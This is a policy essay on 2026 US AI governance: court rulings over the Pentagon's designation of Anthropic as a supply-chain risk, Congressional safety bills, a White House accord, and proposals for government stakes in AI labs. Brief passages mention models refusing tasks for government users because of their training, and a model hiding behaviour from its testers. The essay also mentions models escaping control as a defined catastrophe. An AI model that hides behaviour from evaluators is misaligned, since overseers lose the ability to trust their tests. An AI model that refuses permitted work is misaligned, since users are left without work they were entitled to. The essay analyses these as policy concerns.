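The difference comes partly from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 required the Pentagon to show a risk that an adversary would "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as covering hacks and other covert acts, and held that a vendor does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on contract terms. Section 4713 does not mention an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate", which need not imply malice. Katsas could therefore uphold a designation without finding that Anthropic was hostile.

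Under that reading, a company can manipulate a product by openly building limits into it, so almost any supplier of software with safety features could be a supply-chain risk. An agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but this requirement constrains the agency little if courts defer heavily to those findings. Henderson concluded that the law did not authorise the action at all. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own records describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

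The judges also looked at different facts. Lin found that Anthropic could do nothing to a model that the Pentagon was already running. The government had no evidence to the contrary, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Katsas focused on how Anthropic had trained Claude before delivery. That training restricts what Claude will do, and the restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He added that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

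On the refusals, Lin answered that the disease agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the one Anthropic makes for national security work, and that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. These details make Katsas's examples seem weak. His general point is sounder, because the Pentagon has good reason to care whether a model will refuse an order, whatever the developer's motives.

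Lin relied on undisputed evidence that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each version of Claude before using it. She may have trusted that testing too much, because a model can hide behaviour from its testers, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. But this concern applies to every AI supplier, so it does not justify singling out Anthropic.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had responded with a large contract. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Lin noted that the contract's restrictions had caused no trouble for two years, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. The timing cannot show whether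 the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism, because Amodei rejected the clause and criticised the Pentagon's demand in the same statement.

Hegseth made his threat two days before that statement and tied it to the contract clause, which partly supports Katsas, although newspapers had been covering the quarrel for weeks. Michael's memo partly supports Lin, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk. But it also lists the company's contract terms, the approval role it allegedly wanted, and its questions about the operation. Lin went further than the memo by calling the press the principal reason.

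But Lin required Anthropic to show only that its speech was a substantial motive. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that speech had caused the exclusion. The government hurt its own case under Lin's test by telling her in a filing that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless" of its contractual rights. Signing the clause would apparently not have removed that concern.

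The two courts also reviewed measures of different scale. Katsas was reviewing an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is close to an ordinary purchasing decision, while Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies. Stopping the federal housing finance regulator from using Claude does nothing to protect a weapons system, but it makes sense as a punishment. On the evidence in her order, Lin was right about the wider measures even if Katsas was right about the narrower one.

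Lin and Katsas disagreed most directly about fair process. Lin held that the government should have warned Anthropic and heard its answer before acting, because Michael had misunderstood how the technology works and the company could easily have corrected him. Katsas was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards, which § 4713 allows in an emergency. Anthropic told the appeals court that it did not receive the Pentagon's written determination under that law until 19 March, 16 days after its date. The Pentagon also gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Replacing software during a war takes time, but if the Pentagon could keep using Claude for six months, it could probably have taken a week to hear from Anthropic first.

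Politics may have played some part. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee.

### Ordinary alternatives

The Pentagon had the right to end its contract with Anthropic and buy from someone else, as Lin and Anthropic both accepted. Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, describes § 4713 as rarely used and notes that Hegseth invoked it instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

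The government replied that ordinary methods would not cover Anthropic's work as a subcontractor. Lin pointed to a regulation that bars contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has excluded from federal work. But that regulation exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which may well include the standard version of Claude. The Pentagon could still write a ban on Claude into its own contracts. Doing so would be slower and take more work than a designation, but it would not label an American company a threat to the country.

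Hegseth also skipped the steps that might have exposed these options. Section 3252 required him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his six letters to congressional committees mentioned none. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

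### Withdrawing a model during an operation

A supplier's right to refuse a military contract does not extend to withdrawing its model halfway through an operation, just as a surgeon may decline to operate but may not leave during surgery. Suppose a company learns during an air campaign that officers are using its model to choose targets in a way it believes is unlawful. The company might be right about the law, but it would be acting on partial information, and no court could check its judgement in time. Soldiers who planned a mission around the model could die if it disappeared. The Pentagon has the better argument in this case. The company should raise the alarm with commanders, inspectors and Congress, and then decline to supply the next version.

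Anthropic could not have withdrawn Claude this way. Once the Pentagon has installed a version, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see how officers use it, and it can replace that version only with the Pentagon's approval. Michael told Lin's court on 17 March that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration without that claim.

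A different supplier might run its model on its own servers and be able to cut off the military in seconds. The Pentagon can guard against that in the contract by requiring a copy on government machines, a long notice period and a promise not to interrupt service during operations. These terms don't require the supplier to accept all lawful uses, so the same contract can also prohibit mass surveillance of Americans.

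Even with such clauses, a model could still refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. The military can reduce that risk by rehearsing the tasks it cares about and keeping a second model ready. The clauses also would not fix the arrangement Michael described, in which officers would have to call Anthropic for an exception. A commander under fire can plan around a fixed rule, even a strict one, far more easily than around an executive who may be unreachable.

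## The case for rules made by Congress and applied by civilian bodies

Many critics of the government's conduct in 2026 argue that a company can plan around a fixed rule more easily than around an official's judgement. They agree that powerful models need outside checks, but they object to checks that depend on a classified threshold, private letters and negotiated promises. They want Congress to pass a law, a civilian regulator to apply it and judges to hear appeals. By early December 2026, three bills proposed versions of this arrangement, while the White House preferred a voluntary accord with six companies.

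### Why Congress

The government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its launch, and Anthropic could not have predicted this from any published standard. A statute would let developers and their customers read the conditions in advance. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who co-sponsors the SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills, says it gives AI companies "clear rules" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

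A statute would also treat competitors alike. The export order applied to one company, and Executive Order 14409 lets any developer decline a review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the federal standards agency's earlier testing agreements did not include every frontier company. A law could cover every developer above a set size, regardless of the developer's relationship with the White House.

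The Pentagon complained that nobody had elected Anthropic's chief executive. Voters did elect the president, so his orders have some democratic authority, but he can issue them without public debate and his successor can cancel them, as happened to Biden's order on AI after less than 15 months. In a September 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government instead of the companies.

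The last reason is expertise. The NSA knows hacking but has no special knowledge of pathogens. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the health, defence and intelligence agencies jointly publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required safeguards, like the biosafety levels that laboratories handling pathogens already follow. The NSA would still contribute its expertise, but it would no longer decide alone. At present its director both sets the standard and rules on which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that nobody outside can catch errors.

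Civilian control does not guarantee any of these benefits. The Commerce Department is a civilian body, and it sent Anthropic the private letter. All three bills would give Commerce more power, so their value depends mostly on what they would require the department to publish and who could overrule it.

### The White House accord

At the launch of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not just for machines far cleverer than people, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, but Microsoft, which agreed in May to government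 testing of its models, did not.

The one-page accord commits the companies to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force oversees the work and had adopted a charter by mid-October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, so an intelligence official leads this arrangement too.

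The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed dates for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls four central goals. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Board reviews also have a January deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

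The accord's great advantage is speed. Its first deadline falls three months after the signing. Congress has been much slower. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin by checking each company against its own rules. A company that ignores its auditor's findings also breaks no law. The accord could still be a useful trial for legislation, because the bills rely on outside examiners too. If the auditors find serious problems and the companies fix them, Congress will have less reason to compel at least the six companies that signed.

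### Three bills

The proposals before Congress in early December would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ on who does the testing and on how much a developer must prove before releasing a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
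|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Rep. Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Stage | Revision of a July bill | Newly introduced | Discussion draft |
| Regulator | New body in Commerce | New body in Commerce | New body in Commerce |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
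| Release needs approval | No | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes | Yes, with early emergency powers |
| Liability | Fines in the July version | None noted by Hashim and colleagues | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others |
| Limits on capability growth | None | None | Regulator may impose them |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

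MONITOR is the only one of the three with full preclearance. Schiff argued in September that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and must not repeat that mistake. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies.

SAFE goes furthest in regulating AI before release. Government evaluators would test a model even before the company used it internally. This matters because a developer can use a model in its own research months before customers see it. The draft would let Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. The center could also require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated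 AI research, in which models build their own successors.

A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability, because a regulator can count chips but has no agreed unit for capability. The draft's liability rule would also fill part of the gap accelerationists leave by relying on lawsuits while shielding developers from them.

### How an emergency order would work

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed answer to the Anthropic affair, though Congresswoman Lori Trahan has since revised the bill and the procedure may change. Under the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident to which the model materially contributed and which caused at least 50 deaths or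 serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to contribute by helping with a weapon, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of each order. A developer that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10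 million a day for each violation.

Under the July bill, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic reasons. The bill's definition covered help with a cyber weapon only if it was "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic said that several other public models could find the same flaws as Fable, so the outcome of the hearing would have depended on whether Lutnick could show that this was untrue.

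The protection has a gap. The July bill made emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would use the model. A future secretary could probably do the same and avoid the hearing. To prevent this, Congress would have to amend the export law or write a broader exclusivity clause.

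### The Great American AI Act and the retreat from overriding states

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a rival approach, the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In that draft, Trahan and Obernolte agreed to override state laws for three years in exchange for federal audits of the leading labs. Six House members released the 269-page draft, according to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax.

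Besides accepting audits, large developers would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risks, follow them and report safety incidents. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office described this as turning the leading state laws into national standards (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research group, explained that the draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and moved it out of NIST.

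Democrats disliked the override, and so did Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, who called federal preemption a "non-starter". On 23 July the same six members introduced the first FRONTIER Act (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That version would have stopped states only from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), senators were still considering an override in September, along with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. By December none of the three leading bills would displace a stronger state law.

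Dropping the override makes a bill easier for Democrats to support, but it takes away what accelerationists wanted from the trade. It also weakens the argument that federal rules would be predictable, since a developer could face as many as fifty state rulebooks as well as the federal one. Jacobs calls the SAFE draft "a floor – not a ceiling", which means a company could meet the federal standard and still break California law.

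### Who pays the auditor

Regulatory capture, the charge that Sacks made against Anthropic, is a danger for any regulator that depends on the industry's knowledge. Auditors face a more ordinary form of it because the companies they audit hire them. The July FRONTIER Act required the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier, who could inspect unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, even at some risk to its licence.

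Critics gained more evidence in October, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would override some state laws and let laboratories pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Even with that condition, evaluators might be lenient to win repeat business. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

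Part of that criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft sets nearly the same casualty and dollar thresholds for blocking a model as the July bill. The two differ more clearly on examiners, who would register with the Commerce Department and evaluate a company periodically under Anthropic's draft, whereas the July bill required a licence and continuous assessment.

Several measures could make auditors more independent of the companies they audit. The July bill required yearly reports from Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's assessments, because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for funding. Congress could also let the regulator choose each company's auditor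 and charge the company for the audit. SAFE uses government staff, so companies do not pay their evaluators, but an evaluator who spends years inside an AI laboratory may come to share its outlook or want a job there.

### Keeping up with the models

Congress writes laws slowly and rarely amends them, so a number written into a statute can go out of date. The July FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold Biden set in 2023. It let the regulator raise that threshold but, as the summary words it, not lower it. The regulator could therefore exempt ordinary models as computing power grew, but it could not cover a dangerous model trained below the threshold. Such models become more likely if developers keep getting more from the same amount of compute.

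The usual remedy is for Congress to set the powers, procedures and rights of appeal, and leave technical standards to an agency that can update them. That works only if the agency can do the job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill created its regulator in a single line of the definitions, then gave the new office 180 days to write several sets of rules. The SAFE draft has the opposite problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, when the largest training runs would be about eleven times bigger at Epoch AI's estimated growth rate. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, so the secretary could halt models before the standards meant to guide those decisions were in place.

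### When approval becomes a veto

Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until a regulator approves it, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would allow its release unless a regulator blocked it. Accelerationists are right that a licence carries more danger of delay than a power to block. The public would blame officials much more for a disaster they had approved than for a useful product that arrived late. An agency short of staff could also hold up every developer at once without refusing anyone.

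Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If developers already wait for approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, a written licence with criteria and an appeal would leave them better off than an unwritten one. Congress could limit the delay by letting a developer release its model if the regulator missed a fixed deadline. This rule would work worst in the hardest cases, where examiners most need extra time, so the law would also have to let the regulator extend the deadline for stated reasons.

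### The complaint that the bills are too weak

The FRONTIER Act fails the most important test in the September letter to the Senate because it would set no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator would check that a developer has a proper safety plan and follows it, but would not catch a company whose plan promises too little. The July version did ask verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which amounts to a very loose standard.

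On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen, which had also signed the September letter, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

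Those warnings make it hard for the defendants to argue in court that the danger is imaginary. But a sincere warning about a product is not obviously an unfair way of selling it. A judge who agreed with the plaintiffs would still have to define which models were too advanced and then supervise some of the largest companies in the world without a regulator's help. The order would bind only the defendants, so other developers could continue. Anyone who thinks such a decision needs democratic authority should prefer that Congress make it, and among the leading bills, the growth limits in SAFE come closest to a halt. The plaintiffs can fairly reply that Congress has not passed any of these bills.

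### Voters and the new Congress

A poll by the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, according to Hashim and colleagues. Most of the bills would not meet that demand, since a developer could pass every audit and keep building at full speed. The poll is also weak evidence that voters would support any particular bill. People can favour a slowdown in general but feel differently about one that denies them a better product or helps China, and it is hard to tell from a poll on AI whether they would change their vote over it.

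Politicians in both parties are acting as if voters' worries about AI might matter. Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, tells his party to answer those worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

After their victory in the November midterms, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings, including in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Trahan sits and where the July FRONTIER Act stalled. Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. His administration has just told six companies that it would rather work with them than regulate them. Maloy's support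 for SAFE therefore matters beyond a single vote, because SAFE was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

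## The case for public ownership: proposals for government shares in AI companies

The leading bills in Congress would regulate AI companies but leave the profits with their private shareholders. Supporters of public ownership want the public to hold some of the shares. They argue that companies trained their models on books, art and code that millions of people produced for other purposes. The LPE Project, a left-wing legal site, calls the models "worthless" without the public's data. Supporters also expect AI to take many people's jobs, and they object to a few executives making decisions that affect everyone. The government could take a share of the profits to address the concerns about data and jobs, voting rights to address the concern about executives, or both.

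### Three proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the largest proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would owe a tax of half its equity, payable in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 more and give them to the Treasury. The company would spend no cash, and taxpayers would pay nothing for the shares. Existing shareholders would bear the loss, because their stake in the company would be halved.

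A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care, education and housing.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, describes a one-time tax, but the bill would tax a company again whenever it issued more shares, including those it gives its staff. If a lab raised $20 billion from new investors, it would have to give the fund a matching number of shares. The fund would still own half of the company, including half of the new money, so the existing private shareholders would in effect lose $10 billion to the fund. This would be a heavy charge on companies that regularly sell shares to pay for chips.

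OpenAI made a gentler proposal in a policy paper released on 6 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), the company suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in a broad range of investments, with AI companies providing some of the initial money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

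A more definite offer followed in July. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted each leading AI company to give 5 per cent of its equity to US sovereign funds (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* called the talks very preliminary and said the shares might go into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

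President Trump has been vaguer. On 5 June he suggested a "partnership" to reporters that would involve a small stake, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), but he gave no figure. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that officials were discussing a plan in which companies would voluntarily give up shares and the returns might pay for a dividend to every household. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the equity into Trump Accounts.

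| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's ideas | Trump's "partnership" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50% of each company | 5% of each leading lab, as reported | Small, with no figure |
| Who pays | Existing shareholders, by law | Existing shareholders, by agreement | Existing shareholders if companies give the shares, taxpayers if the government buys them |
| Who votes the shares | A seven-member commission | Not specified | Not specified |
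| Who receives the money | Americans, through payments and public services | Citizens, through a fund or accounts | Households, through a dividend, fund or accounts |
| Position in early December 2026 | In a Senate committee | No agreement | No bill or agreement |

None of these proposals is close to happening. Sanders's bill, S. 4825, had no cosponsors when he introduced it and went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). It will lapse in early January, like the bills to regulate AI. Sanders votes with the Democrats, but many of them may be unwilling to take half of every large AI company.

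OpenAI has not announced any transfer of shares. Trump told *Time* on 28 September that he would not nationalise the labs. When the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). Anthropic has, however, proposed national sovereign wealth funds.

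Trump would also need a legal way to take a stake. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that there was none in June. The administration used the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories, to take its stake in Intel, but Axios expects a deal with the AI labs to need an act of Congress. Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund in an executive order in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that no formal fund exists and that a president cannot create one by executive order (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

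### What the public would receive

As of July, OpenAI's latest reported valuation was about $852 billion, according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Portfolio May Be Getting A $42 Billion Upgrade* (2026). A 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each US resident. The public would gain this sum once, and only on paper until somebody sold the shares. By December OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make the stake worth about $180 per resident. It had wanted at least $1.4 trillion in September but lowered its target when investors showed less interest than expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. Similar gifts from other labs would add to the total.

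Sanders promises much more. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations. A 5 per cent payout would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 per resident if Congress spent all of it on direct payments rather than health care or housing.

If a half share of the companies is worth $7 trillion, their total value is $14 trillion, more than sixteen times OpenAI's July valuation. The model developers alone were worth far less, but the bill also covers data centres, advanced robotics and AI chips, so the fund would own half of Nvidia and half of the AI businesses of companies such as Google. Google would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, and nobody knows what that business would be worth on its own. The estimate also relies on prices set by investors who don't expect the bill to pass. They would probably pay less for shares in a company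 whose directors could lawfully put other goals ahead of profit.

Even if the fund were worth $7 trillion, it would not automatically have $350 billion in cash. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same amount per share. Nvidia and other profitable companies could supply some of this, but several labs lose money. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

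When a reporter raised this problem, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens." He added that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. That is true, but it doesn't explain where the payments would come from.

The commission could use its votes to demand dividends from an unprofitable company, which would then have to borrow, sell new shares or spend less on compute. The fund could also sell some of its own shares. If share prices stayed flat, selling 5 per cent of the remaining holding each year would halve its value in about 14 years. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, warns that selling shares could eventually leave no revenue. If prices rose by more than 5 per cent a year, the fund could sell shares and still grow in value, though its share of the votes would shrink. The bill provides that no payout "shall require the sale" of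 shares, so Congress might have less to distribute in a year of low dividends.

A tax on profits would avoid most of these difficulties. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work Sanders's bill builds on, answer that companies can report large profits to shareholders and almost none to the tax authorities. A government that owned shares would benefit from the large profits reported to shareholders, and would gain from a rise in a lab's value years before the lab made a taxable profit. But a tax on companies that already make profits seems more reliable for a government that needs cash soon.

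Sanders often cites Alaska, which pays residents an annual dividend ($1,000 in 2025) from a fund it built with oil revenue. DeHaven objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled. Oil also brings in cash as soon as a state sells it, whereas shares in a loss-making lab may pay nothing for years.

### Separating income from control

The government's stake in Intel is close to a non-voting stake, which brings in money but leaves decisions to others. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using money originally meant for grants. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

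Trump regrets not asking for more. The government has gained on its Intel shares, but it has to sell them to collect the gain, and they rose during a broad rally in chip stocks. As part of the deal, the government gave up its rights to recover money or share profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant to Intel, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Sanders wants control as well as income. His fund would receive half of every class of share, including the special shares that give some founders extra votes. A founder with 60 per cent of the votes would drop to 30 per cent. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, and it would need very few private votes to pass one. A company that underpaid the tax would owe enough extra shares to raise the government's holding to 60 per cent.

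The commission would also put as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

A golden share gives a government control but little or no income. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the Trump administration demanded a golden share as a condition of the merger. The share lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. Later that year, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration threatened to use its veto.

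China also gets influence from very small holdings. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors. The stake brings in little money, but the director can watch decisions from the inside, and the company has good reason to listen to a shareholder whose government can shut down its apps.

Avi-Yonah, who teaches tax law at the University of Michigan, thinks a golden share in each leading lab is crucial because he cares more about giving the government control than revenue. Such a share could let the government veto a foreign takeover or the transfer of model weights abroad. If the veto also covered model releases, the company's charter would in effect require government preclearance, possibly without the published criteria and right of appeal that a statute could provide.

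### When the owner also approves releases

A government that owns part of a lab would profit from the releases it is supposed to judge. When news of Altman's offer broke, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release GPT-5.6. If a delay had cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, a 5 per cent stake would have lost about $4 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a stake would give the government a financial incentive to help these companies grow. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, fears a government "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public, according to The Financial Express.

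Four billion dollars is a small sum in a federal budget of about $7 trillion, and the officials who test models would not receive any of it. The political incentive seems stronger than the financial one. Malay Mail (2026) reported that Trump asked *Fortune* about the Intel gain, "Do I get credit for it?" A president who wants credit for a rising share price has a reason to discourage his examiners from doing anything that lowers it. Spreading the gains more widely could make this worse, because parents would notice if a safety order reduced the value of their children's accounts.

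Ownership could also make the government harsher towards labs in which it held no shares. If the government had owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic in June 2026, the export order against Anthropic would have hurt a competitor of a company it partly owned. Even if officials had acted only on security grounds, Anthropic and its customers would have had good reason to doubt that.

Defenders of public ownership can reply that this conflict already exists. The federal government takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, so it gains whenever a company does well. For this reason, the economist Dean Baker has compared the corporate tax to a partnership. But the tax applies at the same rate to every company, so it gives officials no reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic.

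Altman's wider plan would weaken the motive to favour one lab by having every leading lab give the government the same percentage stake, but officials would still have a reason to go easy on all of them. The plan also depends on the stakes being equal in practice, and Anthropic was not in talks about giving one. Start-ups too small to take part would be competing against labs that their regulator partly owned.

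Another reply is to give the shares to an independent fund. Under Sanders's proposal, the fund's commissioners could not own AI shares, and they could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. They would publish their votes every quarter, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. These rules guard against personal corruption better than against party pressure. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four seats, and the House speaker would do so for the other three. One party could therefore control every list, although no more than four commissioners could belong to it. The Supreme Court has also weakened limits on the president's power to fire officials, so the protection against removal might not last.

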